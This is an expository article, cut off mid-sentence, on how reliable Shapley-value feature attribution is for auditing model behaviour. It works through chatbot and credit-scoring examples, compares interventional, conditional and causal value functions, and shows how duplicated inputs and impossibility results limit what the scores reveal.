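# The reliability of Shapley-value feature attribution for auditing model behaviour

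## Shapley values and the questions an auditor asks

Shapley-value feature attribution divides a model's output among the parts of its input. It comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how people who earn something together might split it. In machine learning, most people encounter it through SHAP, a family of methods and software that dates from 2017. An analyst removes parts of the input in many combinations, records how the output changes each time, and gives each part a score equal to its average effect.

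An auditor could want such scores after a chatbot insults a customer, for example. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. The prompt usually combines the company's standing instructions, documents from a search and the customer's own message, and the auditor wants to know which of them produced the insult. *TokenShapley* (2025) describes a method for crediting single tokens (words or pieces of words), and it starts from much the same question, that of a user who reads a response and wonders which part of the context led to it. But "led to" can mean several things, which need different measurements.

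### Features, coalitions and the value function

A feature is any part of the input that can receive credit, such as a column in a table of loan applicants, a word, a sentence or a whole document. The analyst decides how to divide the input into features. For example, a short prompt might have three features. A is a persona instruction telling the model to play a sharp-tongued comedian, B is a customer's complaint about a late parcel, and C is a line giving today's date. A coalition is a subset of the features that the analyst keeps while treating the rest as absent. Three features make eight coalitions, from the empty one to ABC.

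The value function v gives every coalition a number. Here v(S) is the probability that the model's reply is insulting when only the features in S are present. An auditor could estimate it by running each of the eight prompts a few hundred times and counting insults. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the counts come out like this:

| Coalition | none | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
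| v | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The complaint alone produces an insult one time in ten, the persona alone never does, and the two together do so nine times in ten. The date makes no difference in any combination.

Before calculating Shapley values, the analyst makes decisions that the calculation cannot undo. The analyst first chooses what v measures. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, fit 26 explanation methods into a single framework and point out that removing features can explain "virtually any function", including a prediction, its error, or a hidden layer of a neural network. If v measures insults, the scores give no information about threats. The analyst also decides how to represent missing features, which can be replaced with a fixed baseline, with values drawn independently of the remaining features, or with values drawn conditional on them.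 Finally, the analyst chooses the value of the empty coalition. Game theorists usually set it to zero because no players means no payoff, but an empty prompt is still a valid input to a language model. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, therefore measure the model's response to an empty prompt and use the result as their zero point.

### The formula

Lloyd Shapley, the American mathematician who devised the method, pictured players joining a coalition one at a time in random order. A player's value, as Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defined it, is the player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. Written out for feature i among n features, that is

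$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

N is the set of all n features, and S runs over every coalition that excludes i. The square bracket is the marginal contribution of i to S, which is the value of S with i added minus the value of S without it. The fraction in front is a weight equal to the probability that, in a random ordering of the features, those before i are exactly the members of S. Of the n! possible orderings, |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! meet this condition, because the members of S can be arranged in |S|! ways and the features after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways.

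With three features the weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each S with one member, and 1/3 when S holds both of the others. For the persona A this gives

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{3}(0) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.8) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.8) = 0.4$$

where the four brackets are what A adds to nothing, to B, to C and to BC. The number of coalitions doubles with every extra feature, so for long prompts analysts have to estimate the sum from a sample.

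### The four properties

Shapley values are the only way of dividing the output that has all four of the following properties. Efficiency means that the scores add up to v(all features) minus v(no features), which is 0.9 for the insulting reply. Symmetry means that two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score. The null player property means that a feature that never changes v, such as the date line, gets a score of zero. Linearity means that if v is the sum of two value functions, each feature's score is the sum of its scores under the two, and that doubling v doubles every score. An auditor who scores insults and threats separately can therefore add the two sets of results.

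Linearity is more contentious than symmetry and the null player property, which are hard to object to. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, quote a game theory textbook's description of additivity, the core of linearity, as "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Naudot and colleagues leave it out of their analysis, saying that they never add games together.

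Efficiency probably matters most in practice. Covert and colleagues compare the Shapley value with several simpler rules, including one that only measures what happens when each feature is removed from the full input. They find that the simpler rules also satisfy symmetry, the null player property and additivity, but not efficiency. An auditor therefore has a good mathematical reason to use the Shapley value when the scores need to add up to a total, but loses most of that reason when they don't.

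### From cooperative games to SHAP

Shapley first published the idea in *A value for n-person games* (1953, online edition 2009). Game theory assumed that players could value every prospect they might face, and he wanted them to be able to value the prospect of having to play a game. He was not trying to explain anything. Three axioms determine the value uniquely (later authors usually list four). He also stated his assumptions, including that the characteristic function, game theory's name for v, represents the game adequately. That assumption also applies to models. If the eight numbers above omit something, such as whether the persona comes before or after the complaint on the page, the scores omit it too.

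Statisticians took up the Shapley value before machine-learning researchers did. According to Kumar and colleagues, William Kruskal in 1987 and Lipovetsky and Conklin in 2001 proposed using it in linear regression to divide the explained variation among the predictors. Štrumbelj and colleagues applied it to models' predictions from 2009, at first by training a separate model for every coalition, which takes a lot of computation. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) extended their approach to a range of newer explanation methods.

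A year later, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They noticed that six existing methods all explained a prediction as a starting value plus one number for each feature present, and proved that the Shapley values are the only such numbers with three properties. Local accuracy is another name for efficiency. Missingness means that absent features get a score of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition, the feature's score does not fall.

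Lundberg and Lee state this theorem for a given value function v, meaning a given way of switching features off. Once v is fixed, only one division has these properties. Two analysts who choose different value functions can both satisfy the theorem and still disagree about which feature mattered. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that SHAP gives the one correct explanation, although readers sometimes take it that way.

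### Credit and removal in the example

Three features can be added in six orders. The table shows how much each feature changes the probability of an insult when it is added.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
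| Average (Shapley value) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |

The removal effect, also called leave-one-out, is simpler. It is the value of the full input minus the value of the input without feature i, or v(N) − v(N without i). Deleting the persona lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, a removal effect of 0.8. Deleting the complaint lowers it from 0.9 to 0, an effect of 0.9. Deleting the date leaves it at 0.9, an effect of 0.

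The persona has a Shapley value of 0.4 and a removal effect of 0.8, and both figures are correct. Of the 0.9 total, the complaint alone produces 0.1. The other 0.8 appears only when the persona and the complaint are both present, which makes it an interaction, an effect that features have together beyond their separate effects. Deleting either feature removes the whole 0.8, so the removal effects count it twice and sum to 1.7. The Shapley value counts it once and splits it evenly, giving each feature 0.4, and the complaint also keeps its own 0.1. Naudot and colleagues use the simplest case of this to prove that removal effects violate efficiency. In their example, two features are worth nothing apart and 1 together, and each has a removal effect of 1.

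In the column for A, the persona adds 0 when it comes before the complaint and 0.8 when it comes after. Each happens in half the orders, so the Shapley value is the average, 0.4. The removal effect is 0.8 because it uses only the orders in which the persona comes last.

As early as 1967, Shapley compared his value with something very like a removal effect. In one of his examples, peasants work a landlord's cornfield, and he compares the value with the competitive wage, which pays each labourer the marginal product of labour when everyone is working. The wage can be higher or lower than the value, depending on how output grows with labour. Another of his examples shows how the removal effect can be too low. One person holds a left-hand glove, two people hold a right-hand glove each, and a pair sells for a dollar. Removing either right-hand glove still leaves a pair to sell, so each has a removal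 effect of zero, although removing both would leave nothing to sell. Shapley's value gives each holder of a right-hand glove about $0.17 and the holder of the left-hand glove about $0.67.

Covert and colleagues defend the Shapley value partly on the grounds that removing features one at a time can give every feature in a group a score near zero, even when the group matters a great deal. They conclude that the Shapley value gives the most complete explanation of the techniques they compare, but allow that the shortcomings of the others depend on the use. Their conclusion seems right for dividing credit, and the qualification about use deserves more attention than it usually gets.

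### Four audit questions

An auditor who asks which part of the input caused a harm may be asking one of at least four questions. They may want to divide credit for this one output among the input's features, or to learn whether removing a feature would have prevented the harm. They may also want to know whether the model uses a given feature at all, or whether the same feature causes harm across many inputs. A method can be reliable for one of these questions and unreliable for another, so it makes little sense to call an attribution method reliable without naming the question.

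The Shapley value settles how to share credit more or less by definition. No experiment could show that the persona's true share is 0.5 instead of 0.4, because the model contains no true share, only the eight values of v and a rule for dividing them. The choice of v can still be wrong, and the estimate can be inaccurate. The rule also may not capture what people mean by blame. It gives the complaint 0.5 and the persona 0.4, and the removal effects put the complaint first too, but a customer-service bot exists to answer complaints, so banning complaints would not be a sensible fix. Kumar and colleagues, drawing on research into how people explain things, argue that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why this happened instead of some particular alternative, and find certain alternatives far more relevant than others. They are not sure that an average over every possible contrast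 is a sensible summary. For the company that runs the bot, the relevant contrast is the same complaint without the persona, where the difference is 0.8.

The prevention question is about that contrast, which the removal effect measures directly. An auditor who instead subtracted the persona's Shapley value from 0.9 would expect a 50 per cent chance of an insult after deleting the persona, but the true figure is 10 per cent. This large error arises even with an exact calculation on perfect data. Kumar and colleagues make the general point that the effect of any specific change is just one of the marginal contributions averaged in the Shapley value.

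They also show that a feature's Shapley value is a poor guide to the effect of altering the feature, as opposed to deleting it. Their model has one input x, with mean 0 and variance 1, and its output is 2 − (x − 1)². Someone with x = 1 scores 2 against an average of 0, so x receives a Shapley value of +2. Raising x would lower the score, which peaks at x = 1, even though the Shapley value is positive. In the same way, the Shapley value of a persona instruction doesn't indicate what a milder wording would do.

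A real case resembles the persona example. On 7 July 2025, an update gave Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, a set of deprecated instructions that stayed live for 16 hours, according to the statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. In a longer extract in Willison (2025), the team says it used ablations (tests with parts removed) and other experiments to identify three lines as responsible. One told the bot not to worry about offending people. Another told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, which led it to go along with unsavoury posts earlier in the thread. By that account, the instructions and the posts caused the harm together, as the persona and complaint do in the earlier example. But xAI controlled only the instructions, and splitting the credit between them and its users' posts would not have shown which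 lines it needed to remove.

Whether the model uses a feature at all is the easiest of the four questions to answer when the answer is yes. A single pair of coalitions that differ only in that feature and have different values shows that the feature has an effect. The output alone can't show this. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), which trains models to report whether a suggestion in the prompt influenced their answer, points out that a match between answer and suggestion shows only agreement, since the model might have given that answer anyway.

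The null player property guarantees that an unused feature has a Shapley value of zero, but a feature with a value of zero may still affect the model's output. Suppose a prompt line D, which asks for dry humour, raises the chance of an insult from 0 to 0.3 when it stands alone, and lowers it from 0.6 to 0.3 next to an abusive message E. Its marginal contributions, +0.3 and −0.3, average to a Shapley value of exactly zero, even though the model responds to it in both cases. D's removal effect of −0.3 would reveal this, but removal effects can miss a feature when another can take its place. To rule out any effect of a feature on v, an auditor would have to check it against every coalition of the others.

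Answering the last question, about harm across many inputs, requires data from more than one transcript. The literature separates local explanations, which concern one prediction, from global ones, which concern a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Because Shapley values are linear, if the same features recur in every prompt, averaging their Shapley values over the prompts gives the same result as computing Shapley values for the average of the value functions. Covert and colleagues describe this relation between two methods, SAGE and LossSHAP. SAGE scores measure how much features reduce a model's error across a dataset, and they are the average of LossSHAP scores, which measure the same thing for one prediction at a time.

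Averages can also mislead. Suppose the persona line is in every prompt the company sends, one conversation in a hundred contains a complaint like B, and the model insults nobody in the other ninety-nine. The persona's average Shapley value is then 0.004. An auditor who sees only that figure might well dismiss a line that raises the chance of an insult from 10 to 90 per cent whenever a customer complains. From the single transcript alone, the auditor can't tell whether the problem affects one conversation in a hundred or every one. The auditor needs a sample of real conversations, with the complaints counted separately, to see both how common the problem is and how strongly the persona line affects replies to complaints.

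## What mathematics says about correlated and repeated inputs

In the chatbot example, an auditor could put either the persona or the complaint into a prompt without the other. Many inputs are harder to separate. Older loan applicants tend to have longer credit histories, and a chatbot's search may return the same false claim from five websites. When features carry much of the same information, their Shapley values depend heavily on how the analyst fills in the absent features and on how many features the analyst counts.

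### Three ways to fill in a missing feature

A model that scores loan applicants needs a number in every column, so an analyst who treats age as absent still has to enter something for it. Let x be the applicant whose score is in question, x_S that applicant's values for the features in coalition S, and S̄ the features outside S. The simplest option is to copy the absent values from one fixed reference applicant b, which gives the baseline value function:

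$$v_{\text{base}}(S) = f(x_S,\, b_{\bar S})$$

The interventional value function replaces the single reference applicant with an average over many:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

In practice the analyst takes other applicants' rows from the data, overwrites the columns in S with the values in x, and averages the model's outputs. Nothing stops this procedure from giving a 19-year-old a thirty-year credit history. The conditional value function avoids that by averaging only over applicants who share the values in x_S:

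$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

In their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) compare these three definitions and say that the choice of value function is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. The interventional and conditional versions agree in general only when the features are independent of each other.

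### A model that ignores one of two correlated features

Suppose that x₁ is the length of an applicant's credit history and x₂ is the applicant's age, both rescaled to be standard normal (mean 0, variance 1) and jointly normal with correlation r. The model is f(x) = x₁. It uses the history and ignores age completely. Two features make four coalitions:

| Coalition | Interventional v | Conditional v |
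|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | x₁ | x₁ |
| x₂ only | 0 | r x₂ |
| both | x₁ | x₁ |

Only the third row differs. When the analyst knows an applicant's age, drawing the history without regard to age gives an average output of 0, the overall mean. Drawing it from people of that age gives r x₂, the expected value of x₁ given x₂.

With two features there are two orders of arrival, each with weight ½. The conditional Shapley values are therefore

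$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(x_1 - 0) + \tfrac12(x_1 - r x_2) = x_1 - \tfrac{r x_2}{2}$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12(r x_2 - 0) + \tfrac12(x_1 - x_1) = \tfrac{r x_2}{2}$$

and the interventional ones are simply x₁ and 0. For an applicant one standard deviation above average on both features, with r = 0.9, the conditional method gives the history 0.55 and age 0.45. The interventional method gives them 1 and 0. Both pairs add up to the model's output of 1, and both come from an exact calculation with perfect knowledge of the model and the data.

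Conditional scores are odder for less typical applicants. Someone with a long history for their age, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, gets 1.45 for history and −0.45 for age, although age does not affect the model's output. Baseline values, like interventional ones, give age zero here. They give history x₁ − b₁, which depends on the reference person b, so history also gets zero if b's history is as long as the applicant's.

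Credit for an unused feature looks like a breach of the null player property. It isn't one, because the property concerns v and not f. Under the conditional value function, learning an applicant's age does change v, from 0 to 0.9, even though changing the age column never changes f. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the formula for any linear model of two such features, f = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ plus a constant:

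$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 + \tfrac{r}{2}(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2)$$

The formula for φ₂ is the same with the indices swapped. The first term is the interventional value, and the second is the credit that the correlation moves from one feature to the other.

Credit can also move in only one direction. *RelShap* (2026) analyses a linear model with two columns, where the first determines the second (as a postcode determines a region) but not the reverse. Half of the second column's interventional credit then moves to the first.

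### What an auditor can conclude from each

Age is a protected attribute in many countries' lending laws, and the length of a credit history is a proxy for it. An auditor might want to know whether the model uses the age column. It does not, so deleting the column would change no decisions. The interventional value of 0 is consistent with this, but an auditor who took the conditional value of 0.45 as evidence of direct use would be wrong.

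Another auditor might want to know whether older applicants get higher scores. They do, by 0.9 on average for each standard deviation of age. For this question, the interventional value of zero is the misleading one, because it could reassure a regulator about a model whose scores follow age closely. The conditional value of 0.45 does indicate a disparity, but it is only half the disparity's size, so an auditor who wants to measure the disparity should compare average scores by age directly.

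If the model instead uses age and ignores the history, age's interventional value for the same applicant rises from 0 to 1, but its conditional value rises only from 0.45 to 0.55. Someone checking for direct use of a protected attribute could easily miss such a small difference. At r = 1 there is no difference, because both features have a conditional value of 0.5 whichever one the model uses.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues found the same pattern in health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from four features, leaving out body mass index. The interventional method gave the index no credit. The conditional method did, because the index correlates with features such as waist circumference, and the other features' scores fell to compensate. Chen and colleagues note that the conditional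 method could therefore expose a model's hidden reliance on an attribute its makers deliberately excluded, but that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find proxies.

Chen and colleagues argue that the right value function depends on the purpose. In their first example, they trained a model of loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the top-ranked features to their averages one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. In their second example, they picked 40 of 1,000 genes, simulated a drug response that depended on those 40, and checked how many of them each ranking recovered. The conditional ranking recovered more, because the model had picked out a few genes from each correlated group and the conditional values spread credit to the rest of the group. Chen and colleagues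 think interventional values are the better choice for most uses of explainable AI, where the aim is to explain the model itself. That seems right for most audits too, with the important exception of those that look for hidden proxies.

### The dispute over the right value function

The dispute began with SHAP, whose values Lundberg and Lee defined in 2017 with the conditional value function. But KernelSHAP, their general-purpose algorithm, assumed that features were independent and so in effect calculated interventional values. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, treated this as an approximation error, warned that it could produce "very wrong" explanations even for a linear model, and built estimators that account for dependence. They reason that v(S) should be the best guess at the model's output given only the features in S.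 Under squared error, this guess is the conditional average. They report better accuracy in their experiments, but they measure accuracy by distance from the conditional values, so the results can't show that the conditional values are the right target.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, replied that the approximation was right and the definition wrong. Their argument separates a feature of the world from the number that someone feeds into the program. An applicant's real age and real credit history go together. But if a clerk types a different age into the form, the history field stays as it was. The causes of the program's output are the numbers in the fields, so a causal explanation of the output has to describe what happens when someone sets some of those fields and leaves the others to vary as they normally would. In the notation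 of Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose work underlies much of modern causal inference, that is the effect of do(X_S = x_S), and for the fields of a program it works out as

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is the interventional value function. Janzing and colleagues need to know only that the inputs cause the output, which nobody disputes, and not how age and credit history affect each other in real life. They worried that others would "improve" SHAP by estimating the conditional average more accurately, as Aas and colleagues had set out to do.

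*Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) strengthened the case for conditional values. (The data manifold is the region of possible inputs where real data lie.) Suppose age (x₁) and credit history (x₂) always match exactly. The models f(x) = x₁ and g(x) = x₂ then give every real applicant the same score. The interventional values of the two inputs are 1 and 0 for f but 0 and 1 for g, while the conditional values are the same for both models. So if the other columns determine a protected attribute exactly, a lender could replace that attribute in its model with a formula based on those columns, and the attribute's interventional value would be zero without any decision changing. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues did something close to this with a model of census incomes. They retrained it to suppress its dependence on sex, which brought the interventional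 value for sex down to zero, and the new model still agreed with the original on 98.5 per cent of the data.

They also object that interventional values depend on outputs for off-manifold inputs, which the model was not trained to handle sensibly, and experiments on tabular and image models support this objection. But they also prove that as a model approaches a perfect predictor, its conditional value function approaches the true probability of the outcome given the features in S. The conditional Shapley values then describe how the features predict the outcome in the population, and any two perfect models get the same values however they work inside, which should worry an auditor who prefers conditional values. The models f and g above are interchangeable only while the match holds. They would give very different scores to a 50-year-old immigrant who opened a first bank account last year.

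Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22", and later work has mostly confirmed that neither side can have everything. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, two of whom had co-written the 2019 causal argument, tried to combine the approaches. They draw absent features interventionally but keep only the draws that land in a region Z where real data lie:

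$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\ X \in Z\bigr]$$

This makes the scores robust to tampering with the model outside Z, but an unused feature can still get a nonzero score. In the credit example with r = 0.9, let Z be the band where age and history differ by less than one standard deviation, which contains about 97 per cent of applicants. For the applicant with x₁ = x₂ = 1, fixing age restricts history to between 0 and 2, with an average of 0.72. Age therefore gets a Shapley value of 0.36, which is closer to the conditional value of 0.45 than to the interventional value of zero.

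The interventional value function predominates in current software. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of the widely used SHAP version for tree-based models use it by default, while the shapr package offers a range of conditional estimators. People may also find simpler rules for filling in absent features easier to follow. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a study in which analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to a variant that draws each absent feature separately. This method breaks even the correlations among the absent features, which makes unrealistic inputs more common.

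### Asymmetric and causal Shapley values

The dispute so far leaves out something the auditor usually knows. Age affects the length of a credit history, and a credit history has no effect on anyone's age. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, use such knowledge by giving up symmetry and counting only some of the orders in which features can arrive. A weight w(π) for each order π replaces the equal weights:

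$$\phi_i^{(w)} = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(\text{features up to and including } i) - v(\text{features before } i)\bigr]$$

The weights add up to 1, and the scores still satisfy efficiency, linearity and the null player property. Frye, Rowat and Feige use the conditional value function throughout. If the order with age first has all the weight, age gets 0.9 and the history gets 0.1. If the order with the history first has all the weight, the history gets 1 and age gets 0.

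An auditor can use the order of features to define which influences are acceptable. Frye, Rowat and Feige simulated university admissions in which men and women applied to different departments at different rates. In one dataset, 62 per cent of men and 38 per cent of women got in, purely because of the departments they chose. In the other, men also benefited from referrals that the data did not record. They trained a neural network on each dataset and put department before gender in the order, so that gender got credit only for what it added once the department was known. Gender's score vanished only for the first model. Ordinary Shapley values couldn't distinguish the two cases, because both networks used gender to some extent. But the test relies on the assumption that gender can fairly affect admission through choice of department, which the auditor has to defend on other grounds.

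Causal Shapley values keep all the feature orderings but change the value function. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) applies the do-operator to the real world, whereas Janzing and colleagues apply it to the program's input fields. Setting a person's age therefore also changes their likely credit history. The paper illustrates this with a model that predicts bike rentals from the season and the temperature. Interventional values explain the forecast for a 13-degree day the same way in autumn and winter, although 13 degrees is cool for autumn and warm for winter.

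They compare the methods on a linear model that uses only one of two features, under several causal structures. Applied to the credit example, their results give the following scores, with the history first and age second. The columns show the scores under three possible explanations for the correlation.

| Method | Age affects history | History affects age | A third factor affects both |
|---|---|---|---|
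| Interventional | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Conditional | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.55 and 0.45 |
| Asymmetric, causes first | 0.1 and 0.9 | 1 and 0 | 0.55 and 0.45 |
| Causal | 0.55 and 0.45 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

Rozenfeld uses the asymmetric scores to argue against the conditional ones. The conditional values of 0.55 and 0.45 are the averages of the scores if age affects credit history (0.1 and 0.9) and the scores if credit history affects age (1 and 0). An analyst who uses conditional values therefore gives half the weight to the absurd assumption that credit history affects age, without stating it. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional approach is fundamentally flawed, while the difficulties with interventional values are practical ones that better extrapolation could reduce. The criticism of conditional values is convincing if the scores are supposed to be causal,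 but less so for an auditor who only wants to know which features carry information about the output.

Both causal methods depend on accurate causal knowledge, and Kumar and colleagues consider asymmetric values' sensitivity to it a significant limitation. In an example from Heskes and colleagues, a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/4. If the analyst specifies that the first feature comes before the second, with a causal effect of zero strength, the asymmetric scores become 0 and 1/2. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026), which applies asymmetric values to genetic data, treats the order as irrelevant once the analyst draws features independently, but this example shows that the order still matters when features interact. *Causal SHAP* (2025) describes a way to learn the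 causal structure from the data instead. Frye, Rowat and Feige had already cautioned that the performance of such methods varies widely, and advised users to have an expert check any causal claim first.

A newer criticism is that Shapley values can mislead even when a model uses a feature for a good reason. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a doctor who tests for diabetes by measuring blood glucose in a patient who has eaten breakfast. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise glucose. In their equations, a reading of 129 implies a 95 per cent chance of diabetes after a breakfast with 30 units of carbohydrate, but about a 0.1 per cent chance after one with 90, because the larger breakfast explains the reading. A large breakfast therefore gets a negative Shapley value, which a careless reader could take to mean that it protects against diabetes. Martin and Haufe propose setting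 the other features by intervention instead of conditioning on them, which brings the score for breakfast to zero. That zero would be wrong for an audit of the model, since a good diagnostic model has to use the breakfast to interpret the glucose reading.

### Five copies of one claim

Repetition in a prompt raises a similar problem without any statistics. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, and its prompt contains five copies of a false claim, from five search results, and one phrase that urges it to be bold. Let v be 0.7 if at least one copy is present, plus 0.3 if the phrase is present, so that the full prompt always produces the bad advice. (How the auditor makes words absent is a separate problem, which is left aside here.)

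Each copy of the claim adds 0.7 if it comes before the other four, and nothing otherwise. It comes first in one-fifth of the orders, so its Shapley value is 0.7 / 5 = 0.14. The phrase adds 0.3 in every order, so its value is 0.30. The phrase therefore ranks first, with more than twice the score of any copy, although the claim contributes more than twice as much to the harm. Three copies would be enough to put the phrase first, since 0.7 / 3 is about 0.23.

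An auditor who works down such a list will be slow to find the cause. Deleting the phrase lowers the probability of bad advice from 1 to 0.7, and deleting four of the five copies of the claim as well leaves it at 0.7. The probability falls further only when the auditor deletes the last copy. Removal effects don't help either, because every copy has a removal effect of zero.

The even split follows from symmetry, a property Frye, Rowat and Feige argue against because of this kind of redundancy. If the copies can be added only in the order they appear in the prompt, the first gets 0.7 and the rest get 0. The claim then ranks first again, but the result suggests that the first website was responsible, even though deleting that copy alone would change nothing.

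Adding up the five scores recovers the correct 0.7 here because the claim and the phrase act separately. When features interact, the sum is wrong too. Kumar and colleagues proved this algebraically for a model with two features, A and B, and an exact duplicate of B. The duplicate lowers the weight on A's marginal contribution to the empty coalition from 1/2 to 1/3, and raises the weight on its contribution when B is present from 1/2 to 2/3.

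The insulting chatbot shows the effect. The persona had a Shapley value of 0.4 and the complaint 0.5. Suppose the customer pastes the complaint in twice, and the second copy has no effect on the model. The persona adds 0.8 whenever at least one copy comes before it, which now happens in two-thirds of the possible orders instead of half, so its score rises to 0.53. The two copies of the complaint get about 0.18 each, or 0.37 together. Repeating the complaint has therefore lowered its total score and put the persona first. Kumar and colleagues point out that, for tabular data, two fairness audits of the same function can produce different numbers because one of them counts a perfectly correlated column as a separate feature. In text, whoever wrote the prompt may control the number of copies, and could hide a passage's influence by repeating it to lower its score.

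### Grouping features

To fix this, the auditor treats all the copies as one feature that is either present or absent as a whole. The medical prompt then has two features, with Shapley values of 0.7 and 0.3, and the values for the insulting chatbot return to 0.4 for the persona and 0.5 for the complaint. The auditor has to form the groups before calculating any Shapley values. Aas and colleagues propose combining the Shapley values of dependent features after calculating them one by one. This makes the results easier to read, but where features interact, it can't undo the shift that Kumar and colleagues found. *groupShapley* (2021) calculates Shapley values for the groups themselves.

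To form the groups, the auditor needs to know which passages the model treats as interchangeable, and a human reader might judge this differently. A text search finds exact copies but misses a paraphrase, a translation, or a table of figures that implies the same false claim. The individual scores don't show which passages belong together either. Five features that each score 0.14 could be five copies of one claim, or five unrelated phrases that each add 0.14 on their own.

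An auditor who suspects that a group of inputs matters can test it by deleting its members one at a time and then all together. In the medical prompt, the single deletions change nothing and the joint deletion lowers the probability by 0.7. Deleting a few passages at a time without a suspected group would fail, because the claim's share of the harm stays the same as long as one copy remains. If the auditor misses one paraphrase and groups only four of the five copies, the group and the remaining copy each get 0.35 of the credit, and deleting the whole group still has no effect.

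Groups can also be too wide. If the auditor puts the false claim and the bold phrase in one group, the group gets a score of 1 and the auditor can't tell which of them to remove. If a group holds one passage that raises the risk and another that lowers it by the same amount, the group can score zero even though the model responds to both. Repetition sometimes has its own effect. If a model gives a claim more weight when it appears five times than when it appears once, v rises with the number of copies, and treating the copies as one feature hides the harm that repetition added.

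## What has been proved about exact attributions

Even if an auditor could calculate every Shapley value exactly, for independent features, they might still be unable to answer their question. A prompt with only two features is enough to show why.

### Two games with the same scores

In the both-needed game, a model gives a harmful reply only when features A and B are both present. In the either-suffices game, one of them is enough.

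| Coalition | none | A | B | AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v, both needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| v, either suffices | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With two features, a feature's Shapley value is the average of what it adds alone and what it adds when the other is already present, which is its removal effect. Suppose a model produces a harmful output only when features A and B are both present. A then adds 0 alone and 1 after B, so its Shapley value is 1/2. If either feature is enough to produce the output, A adds 1 alone and 0 after B, which also averages to 1/2. B has the same score as A in both cases. But deleting A stops the harmful output in the first case and changes nothing in the second. An auditor who has only the two scores can't tell which case applies, but could find out by running the prompt once more without A.

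Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*. For any game in which each coalition either causes the harm or doesn't, there is a second game in which a coalition wins if deleting it from the full input would end the harm. Every feature has the same Shapley value in both games. Applying this construction to the both-needed game gives the either-suffices game. An auditor therefore can't tell from Shapley values whether they came from a list of the coalitions that cause a harm or a list of the coalitions whose removal prevents it, however many features there are.

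Kumar and colleagues use a related example from the literature on explanation. A species of beetle grows unusually long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations, and one beetle has both. People tend to name the temperature as the explanation, because neither mutation was necessary. Kumar and colleagues think this preference conflicts with any method that splits the result additively. If long wings count as 1 and normal wings as 0, the temperature gets a Shapley value of 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6. These values rank the temperature first, but they don't show that removing either mutation alone would have made no difference.

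### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what one can infer from attributions about a model's response to small changes in a feature. It treats the inference as a hypothesis test. The null and alternative hypotheses each describe how the model behaves near the example x. For instance, the null hypothesis might be that the model's output does not change with income, and the alternative that it rises with income. A test h is any rule that takes the attributions and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis.

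Let F₀ be the models for which the null hypothesis is true, F₁ those for which the alternative is true, and Φ(f) the list of attributions for model f. Specificity and sensitivity are then

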